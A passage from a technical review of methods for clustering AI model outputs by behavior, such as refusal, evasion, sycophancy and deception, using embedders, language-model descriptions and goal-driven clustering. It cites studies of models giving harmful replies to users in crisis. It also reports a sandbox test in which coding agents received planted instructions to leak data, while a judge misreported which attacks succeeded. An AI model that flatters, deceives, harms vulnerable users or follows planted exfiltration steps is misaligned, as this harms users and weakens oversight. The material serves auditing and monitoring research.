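| InBedder, largest model | 72.7 | 1.4 | 55.4 |
| GSTransform on UAE | 73.7 | 34.7 | 63.0 |

The first two columns are V-measures out of 100. The last column is the percentage of times a text was closer to a text with the same label than to one with the other label, so random guessing would score 50.

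InBedder beat UAE by 20 points on news but did no better on counterfactuals or toxicity. An embedder's success at following an instruction about location is therefore weak evidence that it will follow one about how a text treats its reader.

GSTransform did much better on counterfactuals, but its labels came from a language model that had read 3,000 of the texts. This makes it more like training a probe on a judge's labels than giving an embedder an instruction. Even with these labels, the toxicity result is poor. Since the transformation is linear, one possible reason is that UAE's vectors contain too little information about toxicity.

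A random sample would also contain too few examples of a rare behavior to form a group or train a transformation. If one output in a thousand is deceptive, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three deceptive outputs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is sensitive to imbalanced data.

### Borrowing a language model's attention

*Lend Me Your Eyes*, from October 2026, presents a method called Attention Relay that needs no training. Attention Relay uses a chat model to identify which words matter for a question, then has an ordinary embedder give those words more weight.

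In a language model, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. The researchers give a chat model the text followed by a question, and ask for a one-word answer. They then record how much attention the last position, where the model is about to answer, pays to each token of the text. A layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads. If head h gives token j the attention αₕⱼ, the token's reading weight is

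wⱼ = Σₕ αₕⱼ / Σₖ Σₕ αₕₖ

The denominator covers all the tokens in the text, so the weights add up to 1. The text comes before the question and the model reads from left to right, so the question can't change the text's token states, only how much the last position attends to each token.

The chat model and the embedder may cut the text into different tokens. The method therefore spreads each reading weight over the characters of its token and adds up the characters in each of the embedder's tokens. It then multiplies these weights by the embedder's own pooling weights rᵢ:

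r′ᵢ = rᵢwᵢ^β / Σₖ rₖwₖ^β

With mean pooling, every rᵢ is the same. Setting β to 0 leaves the embedder unchanged, and larger values concentrate the embedding on the words that the chat model attended to most. The researchers set β to 1. In embedders that pool through a single token, the method makes the same change to that token's attention in every layer.

Suppose a ten-token business article from Japan has nine tokens about business, each with the state (1, 0), and one token naming the country, with the state (0, 1). Mean pooling gives (0.9, 0.1). A business article from Brazil, whose country token has the state (0, −1), gives (0.9, −0.1), so the cosine similarity between the two is 0.98. If the question is where the news happened, and the chat model gives the country token a reading weight of 0.55 and every other token 0.05, the embeddings become (0.45, 0.55) and (0.45, −0.55), and their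 similarity falls to −0.20. For a sports article from Japan, whose other tokens have the state (−1, 0), similarity with the Japanese business article rises from −0.98 to 0.20. The Japanese business article's nearest neighbor changes from the Brazilian business article to the Japanese sports article.

The researchers tested six chat models with ten embedders, and nearly every combination responded to instructions. The table shows some results with a small Qwen3 chat model.

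| Embedder | News topic and location | Emotion or need | One question per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 56.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| BGE-large with Attention Relay | 67.2 | 157.8 | 20.3 |
| MPNet | 56.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| MPNet with Attention Relay | 66.3 | 135.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with instruction | 68.4 | 190.0 | −1.7 |

The emotion-or-need column uses the IntentEmotion messages but adds the two success rates instead of taking their harmonic mean. An embedder that ignores the question scores 100, and one that always follows it scores 200. The smallest Qwen3-Embedding model's score means that it follows the question in 95% of cases on average, well ahead of Attention Relay. But GPT-4 wrote the messages to sound optimistic or frustrated, so their emotions may be more obvious than in messages from real customers.

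The news articles show that a property can be readable from embeddings without dominating how they cluster. A linear probe could identify an article's country from the unmodified embeddings with 94% to 96% accuracy. Attention Relay's reweighting changed that accuracy by less than a point but raised the V-measure for location by 15 to 27 points.

Probe accuracy also rose, by 3 to 11 points, on a dataset of single sentences where the task is to identify the type of one named entity. Averaging had apparently diluted the information about the entity, which made its type harder to identify. This suggests that reweighting could help detect a short refusal inside a long answer.

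Several controls support the idea that the gain comes from the words the chat model attends to. With BGE-large, shuffling the weights within each text left at most about a third of the gain. Removing the 10% of words with the highest weights eliminated most of the gain, while removing a random 10% eliminated at most a quarter. Chat models also produced larger gains than the same models before instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests).

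### When every pair has its own question

The last column of the table shows correlations on the InstructSTSB test, multiplied by 100. Qwen3-Embedding followed the question almost perfectly when there were only two questions, one about emotion and one about need, but its score fell to about zero when each pair of sentences had its own question.

*Lend Me Your Eyes* offers a possible explanation. Instruction training usually uses one instruction for a whole task, which may teach the embedder to shift all of the task's embeddings instead of finding the words a question is about. Moving every vector by the same amount is unlikely to have produced the score of 190, because it would leave the distances between texts unchanged. The embedder may have learned to emphasize familiar aspects such as emotion without learning to handle a question that applies to only one pair.

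The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Qwen3-Embedding, because the researchers wrote task descriptions for the news and customer messages but used the raw questions for the sentence pairs. However, the scores with Attention Relay show that the questions provide usable information.

Embedders without instruction training did worse with a question added to the input than without it. The four tested this way scored between −8.5 and −13.7 on the sentence pairs. Putting the same question into both inputs may make any two texts look more alike, whether or not their answers match.

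### Instructions about subject, form and audience

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tests embedders on text written by language models. It contains 62,899 documents that 25 models wrote to specifications such as subject, form (a sermon or a map, for example), audience and register. The newer documents combine these properties independently, which produces oddities such as professional sermons about biotechnology, so an embedder can't identify sermons by religious subject alone.

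In the instruction tests, the embedder has to find documents that match on one property and differ on another. The search scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when matching documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The last column gives the AUC from a separate test without instructions, which uses similarity to tell whether two documents share the property. Guessing scores 0.5 on that test.

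| Property to match | Median search score | Best search score | Median AUC for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, with a different form | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Topic, with a different subject | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Form, with a different subject | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Audience, with a different register | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Bommarito concludes that methods follow instructions about subject to a useful degree, but not instructions about form or audience. The raw scores exaggerate the difference, because the benchmark has 21 subjects and 133 forms. If all classes were equally common, a random ranking would score about 0.05 for subject and 0.007 for form. On that assumption, the median method scores about ten times the random score on subject and six times on form.

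Topic has the same problem. In pairwise comparisons, embeddings detect a shared topic about as well as a shared subject, but the search score for topic is much lower. Searching by topic is harder because there are many more topics than subjects and because the subject must differ.

Unequal numbers of classes don't affect the pair test, because half of its pairs always match. Scores on that test are still lower for form than for subject, and scores for audience are close to chance. The ranking of properties therefore seems real, though the search scores can't show how large the differences are.

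*SHELF* is weaker evidence about whether embedders follow instructions. Most of the 25 methods it tests weren't built to take instructions, and two only count words. Bommarito also gave every embedder the same plain input, without the prefixes recommended for each, which may have put Qwen3-Embedding at a disadvantage. He notes that the task doesn't separate how well an embedder follows an instruction from how strongly its embeddings already reflect the property.

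The register results suggest that embeddings sometimes do contain the information. A linear classifier on the embeddings of EmbeddingGemma, a small model from Google, identified which of eight registers a document used with an average F1 score of 0.60. Word counts did slightly better, at 0.64. But when Bommarito clustered the documents, the best match between clusters and registers was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like location in the news articles, register can be read from the embeddings but doesn't dominate them. Unlike location, register usually isn't named by any single word in the document, so a method that reweights words has no obvious words to emphasize.

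### Selecting words and inferring properties

An embedder can follow some instructions by selecting words already in the text. If the question is which country the news happened in and the article mentions Japan, giving more weight to "Japan" is enough. Other cases require an inference. If the article describes a strike in Osaka without naming Japan, the embedder has to use the fact that Osaka is in Japan.

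*Lend Me Your Eyes* tested this by clustering articles that name a country or its people separately from those that only imply the location. For four of the five embedders, the gain in location V-measure was two to six times larger when the text named the country. Attention Relay passes on only weights, so even if the chat model knows that Osaka is in Japan, that knowledge never reaches the embedder. The new embedding is still a weighted mixture of vectors that the embedder computed itself.

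Qwen3-Embedding, used here without its own instruction mode, was the exception and gained about as much in both cases. It was the only one of the five built on a large language model. Its token states for "Osaka" may already contain the link to Japan, so selecting the word would also select the country.

Selection may also fail when the answer depends on how several words relate. In one of the datasets, the task is to identify the relation between two people or things in a sentence. With weights from a Llama chat model, Attention Relay lowered the score for all five embedders, although weights from two other models raised it. The right words may have received more weight, but weighting "Anna" and "Boris" doesn't show who teaches whom.

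An embedder may miss a property that depends on what the whole text does, but it can select one that many words indicate, even if the text never names it. When Bommarito deleted the words for each document's subject, topics and form, the average subject classification score fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. A document about medicine still contains "dose," "patient" and "infection" even if the word "medicine" never appears.

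InBedder could in principle go beyond selection, because it learned to answer questions whose answers aren't in the text. Its failure on toxicity and counterfactuals suggests this ability is limited, at least in a model built on Llama 2, from 2023. An instruction also failed when Jiang and colleagues clustered solutions to math problems. A newer language model might make better inferences, but that wouldn't fix the problem if its embedding training rewards only topics and keywords.

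### What instructions could do for the four behaviors

Peng and colleagues, Feng and colleagues and *Lend Me Your Eyes* didn't test instructions about refusal, evasion, flattery or deception, so the table below is an inference from their results. It uses the invented amoxicillin examples.

| Behavior | Possible instruction | Words to select | What the embedder must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "Does the answer decline the request?" | "I can't advise you" | Whether the model is refusing or quoting someone |
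| Evasive answer | "Does the answer say whether the two drugs are safe together?" | None | That the warning is missing |
| Sycophancy | "Does the answer flatter the user?" | "a smart choice" | Whether the praise is deserved |
| Deceptive answer | "Is the answer meant to mislead?" | None | What the system represents as true |

Refusals are the best candidate for selection. With mean pooling, if the reading weights on a 20-token refusal were ten times as high as those on the other tokens, its share of a 400-token answer's embedding would rise from 5% to about 34%. But the same weights would also pick out a pharmacist's refusal in a story, so quoted refusals would remain a problem.

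When an answer omits something, the text has no words for an instruction to select. The instruction in the table avoids this problem by including the user's request, but it would have to change with every request, and Qwen3-Embedding scored close to zero when the questions changed from pair to pair. An audit would be harder than that test, because the two sentences in each test pair shared a question. To group evasive answers, an embedder would have to give similar vectors to a text that fails to answer a question about drugs and one that fails to answer a question about taxes.

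Instructions about flattery would probably work best for praise, since words like "brilliant" and "smart" are in the text, but they would also pick up deserved compliments. An analyst could embed the user's message together with the answer, but then the instruction would be about a relation between the two. Attention Relay could give more weight to the user's belief and the model's agreement without representing that the belief was false or that it caused the agreement.

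No instruction can make an embedder separate a lie from an honest mistake with the same wording. An embedder with enough medical knowledge might group false claims about amoxicillin together, but that group would include both lies and mistakes.

An embedding may be unnecessary even where an instruction works. Attention Relay runs a chat model on every text for every question, which took about 4.6 milliseconds per article on a fast graphics chip. It takes the attention weights from the position where the model is about to write its one-word answer. If the question is "Does the answer flatter the user?", the analyst could read that word instead of using an embedding.

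Instructions seem more useful for open questions, such as "How does the answer respond to the user's plan?" The analyst doesn't have to list the possible responses in advance, and clustering might reveal one that nobody expected. GSTransform could also save money on very large collections, because it runs a language model on only a sample.

A direct test could use pairs of flattering and plain answers to the same requests, matched for length. Researchers would embed all the answers once without an instruction and once with "Does the answer flatter the user?", then compare the V-measures. They would also need to try wrong instructions as a control. Peng and colleagues did this for their clustering tasks by having GPT-4 write ten correct paraphrases of each instruction, ten indirect versions and ten instructions for something else. If "Does the answer mention a medicine?" separated flattering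 answers from plain ones as well as the correct instruction did, the improvement wouldn't come from following the instruction.

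## Embedding a description of the behavior instead of the output

General-purpose embedders are good at grouping texts by subject. An analyst can take advantage of this by having a language model read each output and write a sentence describing the output's behavior, such as "Agrees with a false claim after pushback." A standard embedder then turns these sentences, rather than the outputs, into vectors, and a standard algorithm clusters them.

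The table shows how this might work for three answers about colds and one about taxes.

| Invented output | Description |
|---|---|
| "You know your own body, and amoxicillin is a smart choice for this cold." | "Praises the user's mistaken plan." |
| "You have a head for money, and deducting your dog's food is a smart move." | "Praises the user's mistaken plan." |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't advise you on taking amoxicillin for a cold." | "Declines to answer." |
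| "No. A virus causes a cold, and amoxicillin acts only on bacteria." | "Corrects the user's mistake." |

An analyst who embeds the outputs will probably find the three answers about amoxicillin close together and the tax answer farther away. Embedding descriptions of the behavior instead gives the two flattering answers the same vector. Behavior is the topic of these descriptions, so the embedder's sensitivity to topic now helps group the outputs by behavior.

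The describing model can also read the user's message, which helps with behaviors that depend on the request. When a user asks whether amoxicillin is safe with methotrexate and the answer covers only side effects, the description can be "Leaves out part of the question." For sycophancy, the describing model can compare the answer with the user's view and the truth before anything is embedded. It still can't tell a lie from an honest mistake with the same wording unless it has other evidence of what the system represents as true.

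Embedding descriptions also makes searching easier, because the query and the stored texts are both short descriptions of behavior. Ravfogel and colleagues found that ordinary embedders perform poorly when a query is more abstract than the texts it should retrieve.

Embedding a description does not fix the embedder's other weaknesses. "Agrees with a false claim after pushback" and "Agrees with a true claim after pushback" differ by one word, but only the first describes sycophancy. An embedder that puts "Global warming is real" close to "Global warming is a hoax" may well put these two descriptions close together too. Descriptions with more distinctive wording, such as "Gives in to a mistake" and "Accepts a valid correction," should be easier to separate.

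### Keeping the topic out of the description

A description of the behavior can still mention the output's topic. For example, "Praises the user's plan to take amoxicillin" is accurate, but an embedder may group it with other sentences about amoxicillin rather than with other descriptions of praise.

*Hodoscope* (2026), a system for finding misbehavior by AI agents, embeds summaries of agents' actions instead of the raw text. In records of software work, the raw text can cluster by project, such as Django or SymPy, instead of by what the agent is trying to do. A language model therefore summarizes each action without the project's details. Two agents looking for a function in different projects should both get a summary like "search for relevant function definition."

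To write the prompt for these summaries, the researchers collected pairs of actions that had similar purposes but came from different projects and tools, then checked that the summaries of each pair clustered together. The paper reports that summarizing makes discovering misbehavior more efficient. An analyst preparing for a sycophancy audit could do the same with pairs of flattering answers, one about colds and one about taxes.

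Anthropic's Clio, an earlier system from December 2024, also relies on descriptions written by a language model. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behavior from real sessions, follows Clio's method to find out what people use agents for. It takes 10,000 sessions from each of two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A fast, cheap model writes one phrase for each session's domain and one for its task type. *TraceDance* then embeds the phrases and uses k-means to group the domains into 20 clusters and the task types into another 20. A stronger model names the clusters and checks whether they are coherent.

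Writing a separate phrase for each aspect keeps the aspects from competing in a single vector, but domain and task type are both kinds of subject matter. *TraceDance* tests for undesirable behavior using a catalog of 28 predefined families, so its clusters are weak evidence that this method can discover behaviors.

### ProbeLLM's error descriptions

ProbeLLM, the system that Huang and colleagues built to find a model's weaknesses, comes closer to clustering by behavior. It looks for questions that a model gets wrong, using one kind of search to find new topics and another to try variations on a question. The final stage sorts the failures into "failure modes":

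1. GPT-5.2 compares the model's answer with the correct one and describes the error.
2. The system joins this description to the text of the problem and embeds the result with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.
3. HDBSCAN clusters the vectors.
4. A language model describes what each cluster has in common. It receives a few failures from the center of the cluster and some from its edge, each edge case paired with the most similar question that the model answered correctly.

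Step 4 includes correct answers to prevent overly broad descriptions. Suppose a model gives wrong antibiotic doses for children but correct ones for adults. Someone who read only the failures might conclude that the model can't calculate doses at all.

Five annotators tested whether the clusters were coherent. They received four failures from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also gave the descriptions average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness.

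These results show that the items in each cluster have something in common, but it could be the subject of the questions. If four questions are about databases and the fifth is about spectroscopy, an annotator can find the intruder without understanding any of the errors.

Huang and colleagues report the share of failures that didn't fit into a cluster, or noise, for five models. It ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Llama 3.1 8B, noise was 37.0% with ProbeLLM, compared with 60.9% and 77.2% with two earlier methods. Those methods also generate their questions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of describing errors.

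To check how much the clusters depend on HDBSCAN's settings, Huang and colleagues varied the minimum cluster size from 3 to 15 and a second density setting from 1 to 9. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings, they measured how often the pair stayed together under the others. The averages for four models ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. At 0.55, a typical pair is apart under almost half of the settings, though the researchers call the averages consistently high. They didn't vary the describing model or its prompt in this test.

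The number of clusters is also a poor measure of how varied a model's failures are. Across the target models, it rose with the error rate (correlation 0.86), which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that weaker models fail in more ways. But each model faced the same number of tests, so weaker models also gave HDBSCAN more failures to cluster, which could itself raise the number of clusters.

### How much topic the problem text brings back

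Keeping the problem text preserves details that the error description leaves out, but it also brings the topic back into the embedding. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be.

Suppose the problem text makes up a share p of the tokens and the error description makes up the rest. The embedding is the average of a problem vector and an error vector, weighted by these shares. Both vectors have length 1, and the vectors for different problems and different errors are all at right angles. Two failures with the same problem but different errors then have a cosine similarity of

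p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Two failures with the same error but different problems have a similarity of

(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With an 80-token problem and a 20-token description, p is 0.8. Two failures that share only the problem have a similarity of 0.94, and two that share only the error have a similarity of 0.06, so the failures will cluster by problem. If the problem has 30 tokens and the description has 60, these similarities are 0.20 and 0.80, and the failures will cluster by error. A real embedder doesn't combine texts this neatly, and a description usually repeats some of the problem's vocabulary, which would increase the topic's influence on the similarity.

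Huang and colleagues don't compare their embeddings with embeddings of the error description alone, so the actual effect is unknown. Their examples suggest that it is substantial, because the names of two failure modes combine a kind of error with a technical subject. In "Constraint Drift in Relational Schema Design," a model designs a database that breaks the rules it is meant to follow. In "Bitwise Pipeline Slip & Inconsistent Verification," a mistake in one step of a calculation spoils all the later steps.

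According to the descriptions, both failures also involve poor checking. The first model doesn't verify that its design satisfies the rules, and the second writes a check that contradicts its own calculation. An embedding of the behavior alone might group them under "fails to check its work," which could be more useful to someone looking for the same behavior across subjects.

The search also produces topical clusters. When ProbeLLM finds a promising question, it can generate variations that change a name or a quantity but stay on the same topic. A dozen variations on one question can form an HDBSCAN cluster regardless of which errors the model makes on them.

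### Clustering harmful conversations directly

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) embedded the conversations themselves rather than descriptions of them. They simulated users in worsening psychological crises, based on 18 documented cases, and collected replies from four chat models. GPT-5-mini classified 51,693 of the replies as making the situation worse. The researchers embedded each of these replies together with the user's message, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They then used k-means to group the results into four large clusters and to divide those into 15 smaller ones.

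Two of the large clusters each consisted mostly of one type of crisis. Homicide scenarios made up 87.1% of one, and anorexia scenarios made up 94.3% of the other. This doesn't necessarily mean that the embeddings failed to capture the behavior, because some harmful replies, such as celebrating a skipped meal, are specific to one type of crisis.

A clearer sign of the topic's influence is that three of the smaller clusters have the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress."

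| Replies in the cluster | Main types of crisis |
|---|---|
| 11,430 | Suicide (29.1%) and depression (26.2%) |
| 6,720 | Psychosis (77.4%) |
| 2,327 | Addiction (52.9%) |

Together, these clusters contain about 40% of the harmful replies. An analyst who looked only at the largest cluster would underestimate how common the behavior was. Embedding a description of each reply's behavior, such as "Treats a sign of danger as harmless," instead of the reply itself might have put many of these replies in a single cluster.

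The names may also make the clusters look more behavioral than they are. GPT-5-mini read 10 to 15 examples from each cluster and was instructed to identify a specific failure, so it would name a failure even if the replies were grouped by subject. The model that wrote the replies also seems to affect the clustering. In one homicide cluster, "Promoting Aggression and Revenge," 74.0% of the replies are from Gemma, and in the other, "Normalizing Aggressive Behavior," 59.6% are from a model called Euryale.

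Refusals were an exception. Even though the embeddings included the users' messages, one cluster contained 810 replies, almost all from Llama 4 Maverick, that repeated "I can't help with that." This is direct evidence that a general-purpose embedder can group bare refusals across conversations, at least when one model uses a fixed sentence. Qwen3-Embedding's last-token pooling may have given the short reply more influence on the embedding if it came after the user's message.

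Archiwaranguprok and colleagues clustered only replies that a language model had already judged harmful, so their results don't show whether the embeddings could separate harmful replies from helpful ones.

### Grouping questions by which models fail

Another way to reduce the influence of topic is to add information that doesn't come from the text. Saban does this in FailureScope, from June 2026. As well as clustering test questions by their text or by which models failed them, he combines the two:

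z = [αs ‖ (1 − α)b]

Here s is the embedding of the question's text, b is the vector of passes and failures for 18 models, and the double bar joins them end to end. Both vectors have length 1. The weight α is 0.1, so the pattern of passes and failures counts for much more than the question's text.

The text counts for less than 10% because the weights are squared when computing distances. If two questions are equally far apart in both parts, the text contributes 0.01 to the squared distance and the pass/fail vector contributes 0.81, so the text supplies about 1.2% of the total. With α at 0.3, it would supply about 16%.

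Saban measures the separation between clusters with the silhouette score. For each item, a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b′ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b′ − a) / max(a, b′)

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a question is on the border between two clusters. The final result has 25 clusters and an average silhouette of 0.119, which is weak separation. A question with that score is only about 12% closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

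| Weight on the text | Silhouette | Clusters | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 16 | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 25 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14 | 23.7% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 15 | 45.2% |

Saban writes that he chose a weight of 0.1 based on its silhouette score, but a weight of 0.3 scored more than twice as high. The better argument for 0.1 is that it leaves only 3% of the questions as noise.

He defended the low score with a permutation test. He kept the cluster labels but shuffled each model's passes and failures among the questions, which destroys any pattern of models failing together. None of the 1,000 shuffles matched the real score. This shows that the labels depend on shared failures, but the test is easy to pass because the labels came from the unshuffled data. A harder test would cluster each shuffled dataset again and compare its best separation with the real score.

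The way he filled in missing results mattered much more than the shuffling test suggests. Filling them in with each model's average gave the silhouette of 0.119, while using each question's average gave 0.775 and only 10 clusters. The filled-in values can make questions look alike, so a higher silhouette isn't necessarily better. But the number and shape of the clusters clearly depend on how missing results are filled in, which has nothing to do with how the models behaved.

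The clusters' names are also uncertain. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model judged that only 54.7% of sampled questions matched their cluster's name, compared with 93.3% for clusters about arithmetic.

Weakly separated clusters can still be useful. Saban used them to choose 50 questions for testing a new model, then ranked the clusters by how badly the model did on each. The rank correlation with the model's full results was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random questions and 0.64 for a sample balanced across benchmarks. With 100 questions, the balanced sample did slightly better than the cluster-based one.

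For a safety audit, each prompt's vector could record which models flattered the user in response. This would group prompts that bring out flattery in the same models. The method needs several models, and a judge would have to label every answer. The vector also records only whether a model fails, so a refusal and a dangerous recommendation would count the same unless the labels distinguished them.

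### When the describing model misses the behavior

The main objection to embedding descriptions is that an analyst can find only what the descriptions record. For the answer that never mentions methotrexate, a language model might write "Explains side effects and how to take a medicine." The description is accurate, but it would also fit a complete answer to a different question, so clustering couldn't separate the two.

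Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 answers leave out an important warning, and the model that writes the descriptions detects the omission in 300. Even perfect clustering can find only those 300. If the model detects omissions more reliably in medical answers than in tax advice, the analyst may also conclude that most of the omissions are in medical answers.

An embedding of the output also loses information, but it may still encode flattery that doesn't affect the clusters, so a probe could detect it later. If the description doesn't mention the flattery, a probe on the description's embedding can't detect it.

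No study seems to have measured how often the models that write the descriptions miss safety-relevant behavior. The closest evidence comes from another part of Saban's work, where coding agents in a sandbox received instructions that included a step for leaking data. A language-model judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and the sandbox recorded what the agents ran.

In one type of attack, the judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, but the sandbox recorded no network commands. The agents had only narrated the malicious script. In another type, the judge reported no successful attacks in 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the sandbox recorded successful network execution in nine of them. A model writing descriptions without execution records could make both mistakes, although its task differs from answering a yes-or-no question, as the judge did.

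One way to answer the objection is to give the describing model better evidence. ProbeLLM supplies the correct answer, so GPT-5.2 only has to explain a known error. This works for questions with verifiable answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work. Feedback on a poem has no correct answer, but an auditor could supply the feedback that the audited model gives when the user states no opinion.

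Asking for several descriptions of each answer can also help. One could cover how the answer treats the user's beliefs, another what it leaves out, and a third how certain it sounds. Together they are more likely to capture a behavior that a general summary would skip. But the analyst has to choose these aspects in advance, so the method is less suited to finding unexpected behavior.

ProbeLLM's use of the original problem text also offers some protection, but it lets the topic influence the clusters again. Clustering the outputs and the descriptions separately would avoid that tradeoff. *Hodoscope* uses its summaries only to position actions on a map and keeps the original data available, so an analyst who becomes suspicious can check it. However, the analyst has little reason to check if the summary hides the misbehavior.

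Analysts can estimate how much the descriptions miss by reading a random sample of outputs. If they read 300 and find no overlooked flattery, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs contain it. That still allows for up to 500 cases in a collection of 50,000. For rarer behaviors, they could add 100 known examples to the collection and count how many get a description that mentions the behavior. This would overestimate how many real cases the descriptions catch if the added examples were more obvious than real ones.

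## Clustering by a stated goal with descriptions written by a language model

In goal-driven clustering, the analyst states a goal in words, such as "group these answers by how they treat the user." A language model proposes descriptions of possible groups, and a language-model judge checks which outputs fit each one. Every group therefore comes with a written rule for what belongs in it, and assigning outputs to groups doesn't require vectors. When a language model instead describes each output and an embedder turns the descriptions into vectors, the embedder still determines which outputs are grouped together.

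Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) introduced the method in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*. Most tests of this and similar methods concern topics, places, writing styles or types of test question, so they are indirect evidence about refusals, flattery and deception.

### Proposing, assigning and selecting

The method has three stages:

1. **Propose.** A language model receives the goal and a random sample of texts, and lists eight descriptions of possible groups. The researchers repeat this with other samples until they have about 30 candidates.
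2. **Assign.** The judge reads one text and one candidate at a time and answers whether the description is true of the text. Its prompt tells it to answer "no" when uncertain.
3. **Select.** An optimization program picks K candidates, where K is the number of groups the analyst wants. It tries to make each text fit exactly one of them.

Texts that fit none of the candidate descriptions go back to the first stage. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds in total. If the analyst needs each text to belong to only one group, a language model chooses the best of the descriptions that fit it.

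For the third stage, let mₓ be the number of chosen descriptions that fit text x. The text's penalty is

f(mₓ) = 1 − mₓ if mₓ < 1

f(mₓ) = 0 if mₓ = 1

f(mₓ) = λ(mₓ − 1) if mₓ > 1

The program minimizes the sum of these penalties over all texts. The penalty is 1 for a text that fits no description, λ for one that fits two, and 2λ for one that fits three. At the usual setting of λ = 0.5, one text that fits no description adds the same penalty as two texts that each fit two.

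Suppose there are five outputs, K is 2, and the model has proposed three descriptions. Description A, "praises the user," fits outputs 1 to 3. Description B, "mentions a doctor," fits outputs 3 and 4. Description C, "declines to answer," fits outputs 4 and 5.

| Pair | Outputs missed | Outputs covered twice | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 3 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| B and C | 1 and 2 | 4 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
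| A and C | None | None | 0 |

A and C are the best pair because together they cover every output exactly once. The overlap penalty matters when a candidate description is too broad. For example, a fourth description, "responds to the user," would fit all five outputs. If λ were 0, pairing it with any other description would also give a total of 0. With λ at 0.5, pairing it with A gives a total of 1.5.

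Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since there are nearly 5.9 million ways to choose 8 descriptions from 30. Wang and colleagues use integer linear programming, which finds whole-number values (here, yes or no for each candidate) that minimize a linear cost under linear constraints. The penalty isn't linear, so they give each text a variable aₓ with two constraints:

aₓ ≥ 1 − mₓ

aₓ ≥ λ(mₓ − 1)

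Minimizing the sum of the aₓ values pushes each one down to the larger of the two right-hand sides, which equals the original penalty.

### Results against embedding clusters

Wang and colleagues compared their method with k-means on vectors from two embedders, E5 and INSTRUCTOR, and gave INSTRUCTOR the goal as its instruction. They tested on news articles, encyclopedia entries and 1,024 synthetic texts spanning four topics, four languages and four styles. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over groups after matching each cluster to a label.

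| Grouping sought | E5 | INSTRUCTOR | Goal-driven clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | 86 | 84 | 87 |
| DBpedia, topic | 72 | 82 | 71 |
| New York Times, topic | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| Synthetic texts, topic | 96 | 77 | 98 |
| New York Times, location | 55 | 54 | 76 |
| Synthetic texts, language | 27 | 25 | 97 |
| Synthetic texts, style | 27 | 25 | 31 |

For clustering by topic, the best embedder usually does about as well as goal-driven clustering and uses much less computation. On DBpedia, INSTRUCTOR scores 11 points higher than goal-driven clustering, partly because the language model merged animals and plants into a "biology" group.

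The advantage of goal-driven clustering appears when the goal is something other than topic. Both embedders failed completely at clustering by language, where random groups would score 27. Yet the task was easy for an older method that uses only word counts, which scored 83, presumably because texts in different languages share few words.

Style is the closest of these goals to a safety-relevant behavior, and the method barely beat chance on it. The proposer, GPT-3.5, offered descriptions such as "health and wellness advice," which names a subject instead of a style. With GPT-4 as the proposer and GPT-3.5 as the judge, the score rose to 45. Current models would probably do better, but these results show that stating a goal doesn't guarantee that the descriptions will follow it.

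Both parts of the selection stage helped. On AG News, the score fell from 87 to 74 without the overlap penalty. It fell to 70 when a simpler procedure kept adding whichever description covered the most remaining texts.

The team also tried 12 collections without labels. One contained people's comments on machine-written summaries, and the goal was to categorize the model's errors. Crowdworkers saw a text with two descriptions and picked the right one 80% of the time for the method's clusters, compared with 71% for INSTRUCTOR's. Some of that gap may come from the format, since the method's descriptions were phrases and INSTRUCTOR's clusters had lists of five keywords.

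On average, only 66% of the texts fit any of the eight chosen descriptions. Wang and colleagues consider this a key limitation, but add that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into an incoherent group. An auditor could look for unexpected behavior in the remaining third.

### Related and later methods

A few months earlier, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, had used proposals and a judge to compare two collections. Their system, D5, looks for descriptions that fit one collection more often than the other. It scores a description h by

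V(h) = share of collection A that h fits − share of collection B that h fits

An auditor could let A be answers to users who stated an opinion and B be answers to the same questions from users who didn't. If the description "praises the user's reasoning" fits 30% of A and 10% of B, its score is 0.2.

To test D5, the researchers built 300 pairs of text collections that differ in two ways, only one of which is relevant to the goal. For example, one collection might be in English and mostly about sports, and the other in French and mostly about art. If the goal is to compare topics, "is in English" is a wrong answer. With GPT-4 as the proposer, D5 found the right difference in 27% of cases when the judge picked the best description, compared with 8% when the system picked one at random.

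*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) returns to using embeddings, here to help propose descriptions. The method first finds a vector for each group, much as k-means does. It then sorts texts by similarity to that vector and asks a language model what the most similar ones have in common. It keeps the description whose judged matches best fit the data, then repeatedly replaces the least useful description.

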